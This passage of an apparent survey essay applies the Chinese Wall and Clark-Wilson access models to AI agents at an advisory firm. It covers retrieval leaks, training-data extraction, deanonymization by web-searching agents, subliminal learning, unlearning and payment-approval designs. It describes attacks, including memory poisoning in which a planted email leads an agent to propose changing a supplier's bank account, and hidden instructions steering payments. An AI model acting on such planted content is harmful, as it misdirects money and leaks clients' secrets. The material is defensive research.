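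Output filters also tend to miss paraphrased leaks. In AgentLeak's test set, matching known markers and formats such as account numbers caught only 18% of leaks, because models usually paraphrase. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that removed any run of eight words or word pieces copied from a protected source. It eliminated longer verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a small open model.

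### Choosing a client by accident

Brewer and Nash's analyst knows which company she is choosing when she opens her first file. A search can make that choice for her.

Carla has just joined the firm to advise Oil Company B. Her row in the access history is empty, so the read rule lets her open either oil company's files, and a filter that checks each passage against her permissions excludes nothing. Let the index hold 900 passages about the offshore licence from Oil Company A and 300 from Oil Company B, all equally likely to come first. The probability that the top result belongs to Oil Company A is

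$$\frac{900}{900 + 300} = 75\%$$

If the gate admits that passage and records it, it must then deny Carla access to Oil Company B's files. Three times out of four, her first search would stop her from doing the job the firm hired her for.

The result can be worse if the search returns five passages at once. A gate that compares each of them with Carla's empty row, and updates the row only afterwards, admits all five. The probability that they include both companies is about 76%. Taken literally, the read rule then denies her access to both companies' files, because her row contains the competitor of each. The 1989 rules prevent a row from containing both companies only if the system handles requests one at a time.

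Small error rates also add up. If each search has an independent probability $p$ of bringing in a rival's passage, the probability of at least one crossing in $n$ searches is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.2%, the leakage that Budigi and Sirigiri found before they added database-level control, an agent that makes 40 searches each working day, or about 800 a month, has an 80% chance of crossing the wall at least once in a month. If the firm treats the agent as one subject with a permanent row, it will probably lose the use of that agent for both oil companies within weeks. If each session has its own row and makes ten searches, about 2% of sessions will cross the wall, and the firm can discard them. Ben's own row is harder to repair if he has already received an answer from one of those sessions.

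The firm can make the choice deliberate again by requiring a named client for every session before the first search. If that client is Oil Company B, the gate records it in the session's row and in Carla's, and the database excludes Oil Company A's passages from the search. The gate should also admit passages one at a time and update the rows after each.

### What failing closed costs

Sometimes the gate can't determine whether the agent may see a passage, for example because the passage has no label or the permissions service doesn't respond. A gate that fails closed then withholds the passage. This is the safer default for a wall, but it can make the agent much less useful in a firm with years of unlabelled files.

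If 10% of passages have no label and a question depends on three particular passages, the chance that all three are available is $0.9^3$, or 73%. More than a quarter of such questions would get an incomplete answer, and the reader might not notice. The agent could tell Ben that Oil Company B has no decommissioning plan when the plan is in an unlabelled file.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists three ways an agent can respond when the user is allowed to see only part of an answer: reject the question, answer the permitted part with an explanation, or ask the user to narrow the question. A partial answer is usually the most helpful, but the explanation can reveal restricted information. If the agent tells Ben that it left out two of another client's documents about the licence, he learns that another client wants the licence. Search scores can also reveal whether a particular document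 is in the store (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026, *Agents That Know Too Much*). It is safer for the agent to tell Ben with every answer that it searched only labelled files he may read, whether or not it withheld anything.

The firm also needs to measure which permitted requests its gate blocks. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) observes that a test of only forbidden requests can't distinguish a selective control from one that blocks everything, so it pairs each forbidden use with a permitted use that the task requires. At the advisory firm, a tester could request Oil Company A's bid once as Ann and once as Ben, and the gate would pass only if Ann got the file and Ben didn't.

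### Harmless pieces that add up

Some of these drawbacks would disappear if the firm could sanitise its documents, as Brewer and Nash assumed, and let every session search them. But retrieval makes it easier to infer what sanitising was meant to hide.

One sanitised note might report that an oil client will borrow 60% of the price of an offshore licence. Another, written by a different team, might report that a bank client has set aside $240 million for that loan. Neither note contains the bid or names a company, and a reviewer could reasonably approve each of them. Together they give

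$$\frac{\$240\text{ million}}{0.6} = \$400\text{ million}$$

An analyst would have to find both notes and notice the connection, but a search for "licence financing" is likely to put them together in the agent's context. The notes are sanitised, so the read rule allows this and the access history shows no conflict.

Labels on individual passages can't prevent it, because the secret appears only in the combination. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* therefore calls for enforceable policies on aggregation but doesn't propose a particular system. The firm could start by having reviewers read each new note alongside everything the firm has already released about the same deal. That would catch this pair, but not a combination that includes a fact from outside the firm.

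### Can an agent work out who the client is?

Text can still contain details that point to a person after their name is removed. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from clues scattered through ordinary text.

Agents with web search can go further and identify the person behind a text. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. A second team, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), identified nine of 33 scientists in the same dataset, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and were unsure of the true rate. The agent in *From Weak Cues to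 Real Identities* (2026) found candidate publications using fairly ordinary clues: research methods, equipment and the structure of collaborations.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, so they knew the correct answer for each one. They removed direct identifiers and told the models to name the subject. The five strongest set-ups succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 89% and 97% of high-confidence answers were correct.

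Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 interviews. The table shows average success across 12 combinations of model and settings.

| Treatment | Subjects identified (%) |
|---|---|
| No further treatment | 75.1 |
| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0 |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9 |
| Redacting passages that a model trained on earlier attacks had flagged | 35.1 |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2 |
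| Instructing the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6 |

After ordinary masking, at least one set-up still identified the subject in 85.3% of the interviews. The masking left phrases such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time, which were enough to identify the subject. The instruction worked best on average, but it mainly changed what the models wrote. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved it. At the advisory firm, the name would then be in the agent's context, where it could influence the advice.

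The rates would be lower for people in general, because Wen and Li chose subjects with public web pages, and the 143 interviews were ones that at least one set-up had already identified. The advisory firm is worse off in another respect, because its agent doesn't have to search the whole internet for a match. The firm has only two oil clients, so if Ben knows that a disguised note doesn't describe Oil Company B, he can infer that it describes Oil Company A. Rewriting the note can't prevent this as long as it's still recognisably about one of the firm's oil clients.

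Disguising company documents also makes them less useful. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, asked a model to predict credit downgrades from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. The model made clearly better predictions from the original transcripts than from anonymised versions. Much of the lost information was in the numbers and the names of companies and executives. A plan to lay off 10,000 people, for example, may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer but a good one at a profitable technology company. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models often identified masked text by reconstructing names and dates from the context. A firm that masks its files could lose useful information and still reveal the client.

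The advisory firm should test whether each document is sanitised. Before releasing a note, it can give the note to an agent with web access and the firm's client list, and ask which client the note describes. If the agent answers correctly, the note keeps its client's label. A wrong answer is less conclusive, since a later model or a newly published article could supply the missing clue.

The test should also include models without web access. Three open-weight models in Wen and Li's study identified 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching, using what they had learned in training.

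## Can a wall hold when the knowledge is in the model itself?

Suppose the advisory firm trains its agent's underlying model on ten years of reports for Oil Company A, Oil Company B and Bank A so that the agent will write in the house style. The model itself has now read the files, so the access history needs a row for it, with every entry marked true. Training broke the read rule when it reached the second oil company's reports.

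Taken literally, the 1989 rules let this model do very little. It may open Bank A's files, because the bank has no rival among the clients, but it may not open either oil company's. It may not write to any client's files, because it has always read some other client's unsanitised information, and the same rule bars it from writing to the sanitised dataset. Starting a new session doesn't lift these restrictions, because the list $H(a)$ covers everything an agent can still draw on. That now includes the weights, so every session starts with all three clients on its list.

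A model that has learned only from published text starts with a blank row in the access record, even if it has read thousands of articles about both oil companies. Training on confidential files can leave a model with memorised passages, facts it has inferred from scattered hints, and general skill. A wall should stop the passages and the facts, but it is less clear whether it should also stop the skill.

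### Why nobody can label part of the weights

Each training step takes a piece of text $d_t$, measures how badly the model predicts it, and moves the weights $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the error $L$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(d_t; \theta_t)$$

The small number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An engineer could log every step and later subtract the ones that came from Oil Company A's reports. The result still wouldn't be the model the firm would have had without those reports, because each later step depended on weights the reports had already changed.

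The weights therefore contain no separate object for Oil Company A. An accurate label for the file must name all three clients, and the only sure way to delete one client's part is to delete the file. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) rejects dividing a model's existing weights by permission for a similar reason: restricted knowledge is almost impossible to separate cleanly from the general abilities that every user needs.

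### Passages the model has memorised

Extraction studies try to make a model reproduce its training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The study recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures aren't a ranking. Most of the study's attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

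A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, whereas a bid file might appear once. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the advisory firm's case. The researchers trained open models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. People's names appeared only in the input text, never in the plans the models had to produce. The researchers then gave each model the words before a name and the name's first letter, and counted how often it completed the name exactly. For Llama 3.2 1B, the count rose from 25 before training to 91 afterwards, though both totals involved only 15 different names. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 83 to 48.

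The hospital's records were private, so the completions before training were presumably guesses. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much guessing can inflate such results. They asked OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, to continue Wikipedia passages for ten tokens. It matched the original for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were just predictable text.

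The advisory firm could use their test on its own model. It would measure how strongly the model predicts the text of Oil Company A's bid file, do the same for $N$ similar files that the model has never seen, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen files that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If the firm uses 99 unseen files and none scores as high as the bid file, $p$ is 1%, which is good evidence of memorisation. A high $p$ doesn't rule out memorisation, because another prompt might still make the model reproduce the text.

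The training method also affects how easily someone can tell what a model was trained on. Full fine-tuning can change all the model's weights, while adapter training freezes them and trains a small set of added weights. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested whether someone who has a text can tell that a model was trained on it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected 99.0% of training texts after full fine-tuning of Llama-2 and 17.6% after adapter training. Recognising a text is easier than extracting it, but a rival with a leaked draft of the bid could use such a test to check that the draft was genuine.

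### Facts that no document stated

The firm might delete the $400 million figure from every report before training. The model could then no longer memorise the figure, but might still work it out from loan papers and drilling budgets, as an agent can from retrieved notes.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether training alone can produce such an inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden places with code names such as "City 50337". Each hidden place had 5,045 training examples, all involving cities at least 2,000 km away. They then asked which city a code name stood for, without showing the model any of the distances. The model gave the correct city 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer questions about local food, giving the right answer a probability of 57% even though the wrong options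 came from neighbouring countries.

In another task, models were trained only on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance, so no single document could reveal the answer. The researchers could still identify the right coin from the trained models' answers for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

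GPT-3.5 generally did worse with up to 200 of the training documents in its context than after training on them, so it probably reached its conclusions during training, where no policy gate can observe them. But the tasks were artificial and supplied far more evidence about each fact than a firm's reports contain about one bid. The models also did poorly when the hidden rule had no name. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now old, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would infer a client's secret.

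Later work found that narrow training can also change a model's general behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several experiments by Betley and colleagues. In one, a model trained on examples of insecure code could report that it wrote insecure code. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds also acted in other contexts as if it belonged to that century. A model trained on years of advice to Oil Company A might similarly pick up A's attitude to risk, though nobody has tested this.

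### Habits that pass between models

Such habits can spread through data that never mention them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything besides three-digit numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

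The teacher and student have to share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* calls this a key limitation, because numbers generated by one company's model won't pass the habit to another's.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile even between copies of the same model. In one test with wolves instead of cats, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers after training, up from 8.9% before. The share fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect also depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They therefore call it an artefact of adapter training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method, so those models may have been trained with adapters too.

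These experiments transferred preferences, which are much less specific than a $400 million bid. But they show that checking a training set for client names isn't enough to establish that it is clean. If a model has trained on Oil Company A's files, everything it generates, including lists of numbers, should keep A's label.

### One adapter for each client

The simplest remedy is never to train on client files. The firm can put its style guide in the context and supply client facts through retrieval, where the gate can check labels. If it needs more than that, it can train a separate adapter for each client. For one block of weights $W_0$ in the frozen model, the common method known as LoRA computes

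$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only the two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. Their width is $r$, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. If $W_0$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together hold 64,000 when $r$ is 8.

An adapter is a file, so the firm again has an object it can label and delete. The gate can refuse to load Oil Company A's adapter for Ben. When it loads that adapter for Ann, it should mark Oil Company A in her row and the session's row, as if she had opened the company's files.

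Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, developed this idea for organisations whose staff have different access rights. Software outside the model identifies the user and selects the adapters. They proved that each answer then depends only on the base model and on adapters trained on data the user may see. They tried three approaches for users with access to several datasets. Running several adapters at once and averaging their effects caused what they call catastrophic degradation beyond two datasets. Merging the adapters into one worked better, but performance still declined as they merged more. Training a new adapter for each combination of datasets worked best but required the most computing.

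With $n$ datasets there can be up to $2^n$ combinations, counting the empty one. A Chinese Wall permits far fewer, because no user may combine two rivals. If class $i$ contains $m_i$ companies, a user may have one of them or none, so the number of permitted combinations, leaving out the empty one, is

$$\prod_i (m_i + 1) - 1$$

For three classes of three companies, that gives 63 combinations instead of 511. The firm may not need even these, because a joint adapter for Oil Company A and Bank A would have the same drawback as a merged note. Ann would do better to use a separate session and adapter for each client.

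*AC-LoRA* also keeps one adapter per restricted dataset, but selects among the permitted ones by similarity to the user's question. Like a search, this could accidentally select a new analyst's oil client, so the gate should require a named client first.

The separation also depends on how the firm makes each adapter. Suppose an engineer loads Oil Company A's adapter, has the model generate practice reports, and trains Oil Company B's adapter on them. Any secret in the reports crosses the wall. The two adapters also share a base model, which is the condition for subliminal learning. The gate would not detect a breach, because both adapters were loaded correctly.

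### Models trained to keep secrets

A cheaper option is to train one model on all the data and restrict what it reveals according to each user's permissions. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, inserts into each query a subtle signal that depends on the user's permissions, and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal shows that the user is authorised. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* adjusts the model's internal activity to match the user's permissions, which requires no extra training.

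Both methods control the model's answers, but its weights still hold every client's information. Oil Company A's bid could affect the advice Ben gets even if the model never reveals it, just as a retrieved passage could.

Differential privacy limits what the model learns from any one training record by capping each record's influence and adding noise. Szep and colleagues found that it cut one measure of memorised names by more than 60% on the hospital summaries, but training became unstable. Jayaraman and colleagues reject it for access control because it only makes leaks less likely. It also fits the wall badly because the usual guarantee covers one record at a time, and Oil Company A's bid may appear in dozens.

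### Can a model unlearn a client?

When Oil Company A leaves the firm, the surest way to remove its information from a model is to retrain the model without the company's files. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard, but notes that it costs too much for modern large models. The advisory firm has less to redo than a model developer would. It only has to repeat its own fine-tuning, and it can start from the original model if it kept a copy.

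Some unlearning methods use less compute by modifying the trained model until it stops producing the unwanted information. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) warns that these methods may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing it, so that a rephrased question brings it back. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering private information from the scores that unlearned models assigned to possible next tokens, without further training.

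Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Representational Inertia* (2026) restored parts of the original model to several unlearned ones, and the missing knowledge came back, but the restored parts may have supplied it, as the paper acknowledges. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can reactivate word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. A rebuttal, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), argues that the paper's measure of memorisation can't support its main claims.

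*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers taught small models to link people at Enron with their email addresses, then trained the models on unrelated text until they gave fewer correct addresses. Further fine-tuning, which used no real private records, raised recovery in one model from 42% to 63%. The same fine-tuning produced no gain in a matching model that had never learned the addresses, so better guessing can't explain the result. But recovery was much weaker when the researchers had applied an unlearning method, and when the links were random.

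Unlearning can therefore make a secret harder to extract, which is useful if the firm can't retrain, but it doesn't justify clearing the model's row. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of models can't yet establish that information is gone once later updates and outside storage are taken into account. The firm should keep Oil Company A on an unlearned model's list until it has rebuilt the model from a clean copy.

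### Is general skill harmless?

These remedies may look excessive, since firms don't ask people to forget what they know. An analyst who has valued thirty licences for Oil Company A does better work on Bank A's loans because of that experience. The 1989 rules let her make that move, and they let everyone read general market information. If training has taught a model only what any experienced adviser knows, keeping it away from clients protects nobody and makes the advice worse.

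This is a good argument for letting the model work for the bank, but not for Oil Company B. Most of what Ann learned at Oil Company A is ordinary skill too, and the read rule still bars her permanently from B's files, because nobody can separate her skill from her knowledge of the bid. A firm that lets one trained model advise both oil companies is allowing it to do something the 1989 Chinese Wall model forbids people to do.

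A firm may be able to justify that freedom for a model, because it can train a second copy that never sees the files. It could train one model with Oil Company A's reports and another without them, then give both the same tasks for Oil Company B. If the only difference is that the first model writes clearer reports, it has gained skill, but if its recommended bids are also closer to A's real plans, it has carried over a secret. The firm would need many tasks, since a single bid near $400 million could be a coincidence.

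Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, in *DOMBA*, apply a related idea to every token that the system generates. They train two models on data with different access restrictions and combine their predictions using an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. General skill should appear in both models, while a secret should appear in only one. Say a model trained on Oil Company A's files gives "$400 million" a probability of 0.5 as the next words, and one trained on Oil Company B's files gives it 0.001. An ordinary average is about 0.25, but the harmonic mean, which is one suitable choice, is

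$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.001}{0.5 + 0.001} \approx 0.002$$

The figure is then very unlikely to appear. A secret that both companies hold, such as a confidential warning the licensing authority gave each of them, would still get through.

### When a strategy contains the secret

An agent can also gain skill without any change to its weights, by writing down what worked after a task and loading that advice for similar tasks. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, cites ExpeL as evidence that such lessons steadily improve an agent's performance. The survey also describes a benchmark, AntiSkillBench, in which skills distilled from people's private records concentrated sensitive facts about those people and made them easier to impersonate.

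At the advisory firm, an agent might save two strategies after working on Oil Company A's bid. One is the lesson that bids need a decommissioning plan. The other is to offer 8% above the reserve price for offshore licences. Neither mentions a client or a bid. But if the authority has published a reserve price of $370 million, the second strategy gives

$$\$370\text{ million} \times 1.08 \approx \$400\text{ million}$$

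The survey describes several systems that scan new skills for names, private values and other traces of the original task before sharing them. Both strategies would pass such a scan. Chen and colleagues, whose deletion tests used random codes, also found that summarising an agent's memory into key facts cut extraction of those codes by about 60%. They caution that the result may not carry over to meaningful facts that a model can paraphrase. A bidding rule is one such fact, and a strategy is supposed to preserve it.

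Hiding the text of a strategy doesn't fully protect it either. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) inferred private skills by comparing what agents visibly did with and without them. Agents that used the inferred versions had an average success rate 6.88 percentage points higher than agents with no skill. Oil Company B could probably work out the 8% by watching the firm's agent apply A's bidding strategy to several licences.

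The firm should therefore label and store every new strategy like any other note. A reviewer can release the advice about decommissioning plans if the authority's published rules support it, since any competent adviser could have found it there. The 8% rule has no source outside Oil Company A's files, so it should stay where it is. When the company leaves, the firm can delete the rule along with the company's other notes. It couldn't do that if it had trained the model on the same tasks.

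## Can well-formed transactions govern what an agent stores and does?

A label can keep the 8% bidding rule inside Oil Company A's compartment, but it can't show whether 8% is correct. The agent may have misread a report or copied the number from a web page that somebody wrote to mislead it. Supplier payments carry the same risk, and a wrong entry there directly costs the firm money. Clark and Wilson's 1987 model, designed for such cases, protects records by restricting which programs may change them.

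### Nine rules and one payment

Clark and Wilson divide data into constrained and unconstrained data items. Constrained data items are the records whose validity the firm wants to protect, such as the ledger and the register of approved suppliers. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including any document from outside the firm. Only a transformation procedure, their name for a program that carries out a well-formed transaction, may change constrained data. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained data are valid at a given moment.

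Say the advisory firm owes $12,000 to Harbour Data, a supplier of market statistics. The invoice arrives by email, so it is unconstrained. Ed, a clerk, runs a procedure called "record invoice", which checks that Harbour Data is on the supplier register, that the invoice number is new and that the amount matches a purchase order. It then makes two ledger entries, adding $12,000 each to the firm's costs and debts. Fay, a manager, compares the invoice with what Harbour Data delivered and runs "pay invoice", which sends the money to the bank account on the register and reduces the debt and the firm's bank balance by $12,000 each. Each procedure makes all its ledger entries or none. Overnight, a verification procedure checks that the ledger balances and matches the bank statement.

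The model has nine rules. People have to establish that the five certification rules (C1 to C5) hold, while the system applies the four enforcement rules (E1 to E4) automatically.

| Rule | Requirement | Harbour Data's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that the constrained data are valid | The overnight check compares the ledger with the bank statement |
| C2 | Every transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data | "Pay invoice" reduces the debt and the bank balance by the same amount |
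| C3 | The list of permissions separates duties | Ed can't pay invoices and Fay can't record them |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure logs enough to reconstruct what it did | The log holds the user, time, invoice and amount |
| C5 | A procedure that takes in unconstrained data makes a valid change or none, whatever the input | "Record invoice" rejects an unknown supplier |
| E1 | Only certified procedures change constrained data | Nobody can edit the ledger by hand |
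| E2 | Users run only the procedures listed for them, on the data listed | Ed can run "record invoice" on the ledger but not on the payroll |
| E3 | The system authenticates every user | Ed and Fay log in separately |
| E4 | Only a certifier changes the permissions, and certifiers can't run what they certify | The engineer who certified "pay invoice" can't pay anyone |

Each permission under E2 is a triple of user, procedure and data, such as

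$$(\text{Ed},\ \text{record invoice},\ \{\text{invoice file},\ \text{ledger}\})$$

The triple specifies how Ed may change the ledger. A permission that paired only Ed and the ledger would let him write anything in it. The US Defense Department's security criteria of the time used such pairs of subject and object, as NIST's workshop report notes.

The rules support a proof by induction. Let $V(S)$ mean that the data are valid in state $S$. If a verification procedure confirms the starting state $S_0$, and every procedure $T$ preserves validity, then every later state is valid too:

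$$V(S_0) \ \text{ and } \ \big[V(S) \Rightarrow V(T(S)) \text{ for every } T\big] \implies V(S_n) \text{ for every } n$$

When 38 security specialists met at Bentley College in October 1987, some questioned whether this argument would hold for anything but toy systems, according to NIST's report. The specialists judged the model a useful first approximation, but not fully consistent or complete. Many thought the hardest problem was whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself a well-formed transaction.

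Suppose the firm requires a director's approval for payments above $10,000. Somebody could enter the $12,000 invoice as two invoices of $6,000. Each payment would leave the ledger balanced, but together they would evade the limit. Agents make this problem worse because they choose their own sequence of steps.

Certifying a single procedure was also hard, so the rules are designed to leave as little as possible to certification. The report of a later NIST workshop still lists certifying transformation procedures as work in progress.

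### Where does the language model fit?

The firm now gives Ed's clerical work to its agent. The simplest design would let the agent write to the ledger and rely on it to keep the books balanced. The model would then be a transformation procedure, and C2 would require someone to certify that it turns every valid ledger into another valid ledger.

Nobody can certify that a model which samples its output will always make correct entries. The same email can lead to different entries on different runs, and any text in the context can affect them. Making the model deterministic wouldn't solve the problem, because it could still repeat a wrong entry, and nobody can test it on every possible email in advance.

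Testing gives the firm only an estimated error rate. If the model handles 3,000 test invoices without a mistake, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar invoices is below about 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one bad entry in 1,000 invoices is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

A fraudster's invoice may not resemble the test invoices at all.

The model's output therefore belongs with the unconstrained data, like the email itself. The agent can fill in a form with the supplier, invoice number and amount, and ordinary code can then run "record invoice" on the form. C5 requires this code to make a valid entry or reject the form, whatever the model put in it. Engineers can realistically certify that, because the code only has to compare a few fields with the firm's records, not interpret the email. "Pay invoice" takes the bank account from the supplier register,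 so nothing the model writes on the form can redirect the money.

This protection disappears if the agent has another route to the data. The workshop's example was superzapping, using a system utility to alter data without going through the approved programs. An agent with a command line or unrestricted database access can do the same, so the firm has to remove those tools or make sure they can't reach the ledger.

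Agents also write software. If an agent drafts a new refund procedure, the draft is only a proposal until somebody certifies it. Under E4, whoever certifies a procedure can't run it, so the agent can't approve its own code and then use it.

Certified code still can't check whether a valid-looking entry is true. If a fake supplier is already on the register and somebody has raised a purchase order, "record invoice" will accept the invoice and the ledger will balance. Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties to connect the records with the outside world. The workshop suggested that a verification procedure could also use a method from auditing, in which auditors send the other party a slip to confirm the transaction. An agent could prepare those slips, but the firm should send them to an address from its own register, not one from the invoice.

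### Authorising effects instead of tools

The procedures control each step, but the agent still chooses which steps to take, which is why Wei and Xiong describe it as writing its own program. A list of permitted tools does little to limit those choices, because permission to use an email tool lets the agent send a receipt to Harbour Data but also lets it send the whole supplier register to a stranger.

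The proposed solution, agentic access control (AGAC), authorises effects instead of tool calls. An effect is a consequence, such as spending money, disclosing data or changing a record, and it includes the recipient and the amount. Before the task starts, a service outside the model issues a grant that lists the effects the task may have. For this invoice, the grant might let the agent read the invoice, pay Harbour Data up to $12,000 and send the payment details to the bank, all within 24 hours.

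Every tool also needs an effect contract, a signed statement of everything a call to it could cause, including effects on third parties. If $\kappa(c)$ is the contract for call $c$ and $C$ is the set of effects in the grant, the gate allows the call only if

$$\kappa(c) \subseteq C$$

As long as the contract is complete, everything the call does is in $\kappa(c)$ and therefore in $C$. An instruction hidden in an email may change which call the model requests, but it can't add an effect to the grant. It can still influence any choice the grant leaves open. For example, if the grant covers two suppliers, the instruction could make the agent pay the wrong one.

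The certification problem returns, because somebody has to vouch for the contracts. This is easier than certification under C2, since a contract only has to set an upper limit on what a tool does, not show that the results are valid. But an outside company may not let anyone inspect its software. Wei and Xiong accept that people will have to assemble such contracts from the provider's description, analysis of any available code and the tool's observed behaviour, without being able to prove them. The guarantee fails without warning if a contract omits an effect or the gate misses a single service.

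Cautious contracts can also block legitimate calls. If a provider can't certify what a call does with particular arguments, the contract has to list everything the tool might do. An email tool's contract would then include sending anything to anyone, so the gate would refuse even the receipt for Harbour Data.

AGAC does solve part of the workshop's problem with combined transactions. Two sub-agents that may each make one payment could together pay the same invoice twice. Wei and Xiong therefore keep one shared record of spending for each task and reserve the money before every payment, so that

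$$\text{reserved} + \text{committed} \leq B$$

where $B$ is the budget for the task. The check and the reservation form one indivisible step, so two sub-agents can't claim the same money at the same moment. If a payment request times out, the retry carries the same identifying key as the original, and the payment service can recognise it as a duplicate.

A budget for each task doesn't limit a user's total, so Wei and Xiong add a rolling limit across all of the user's tasks. They mapped 55 recent systems to the five parts of AGAC and found that few kept shared records of budgets, retries and withdrawn permissions across services. Nobody has measured how much ordinary work AGAC would block.

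### Approving one exact payment

Payments are hard to undo, so Wei and Xiong require fresh human approval before issuing a grant for one. That approval protects the firm only if it applies to the payment the software sends. Fay might approve $12,000 for Harbour Data on her screen while the instruction to the bank contains someone else's account number.

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a way to prevent this. Their software first writes the details of the payment in a fixed format and computes a digest from them:

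$$d = H(\text{payer},\ \text{payee},\ \text{account},\ \text{amount},\ \text{currency},\ \text{expiry},\ \dots)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a digest. Changing one digit of the account number gives a different digest. The format has to be fixed because "12000" and "12,000.00" would otherwise give different digests for the same amount.

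The system reserves the money before it asks for approval. Fay then sees the payment details and approves their digest. The system checks the payment again and issues a short-lived credential that can be used only once, for this payment. The program that sends the instruction to the bank first recomputes the digest from that instruction, and sends it only if the digests match and the credential is unused. If anyone changes the account after Fay's approval, the digests won't match. These checks also stop a person or agent from using approval for one payment to make another.

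Fay doesn't have to approve every payment, because a manager with the right authority can let the agent pay known suppliers up to a set amount. Payments that involve a new supplier, a changed account or a larger sum need approval from a person, who confirms their identity with a biometric check. Approving one such payment doesn't raise the agent's limit for the next. If several people have to sign, each must approve the same digest, so a general approval of a batch doesn't count.

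*Provable Authority* is a white paper from ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, and it reports no tests of the protocol. Existing bank networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so the firm would have to send every payment through a program that checks those credentials.

Matching digests establish that the bank received the payment Fay approved, but not that she was right to approve it. If the agent shows her the wrong account and she accepts it, the digests will still match.

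### A note is harder to verify than a ledger

That wrong account could come from the agent's memory. Suppose the agent reads an email, apparently from Harbour Data, that gives new bank details. It saves a note that the supplier has moved to another bank. Three weeks later, Fay asks the agent, in a new session, to prepare the payment. The agent loads the note and proposes changing the account on the supplier register. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content that the agent stores in one session and acts on in a later one.

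In Clark and Wilson's terms, the email was unconstrained data, and the agent turned it into a note that looks like one of the firm's own records without running any certified procedure. The firm could require all notes to go through a "save note" procedure, but it is hard to say what it should check. Code can verify that a ledger balances, but nothing in the note shows whether Harbour Data has really changed banks.

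Two recent designs therefore base the decision on where a note came from, so each note needs a record of its origin as well as the client label that the Chinese Wall requires.

### Tracing a note to its sources

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) stores every entry with its writer's digital signature and keeps a log in which nobody can alter or delete an entry without leaving a trace. The signatures keep out entries from unknown writers, but they don't help with the note about the bank, because the agent itself wrote it.

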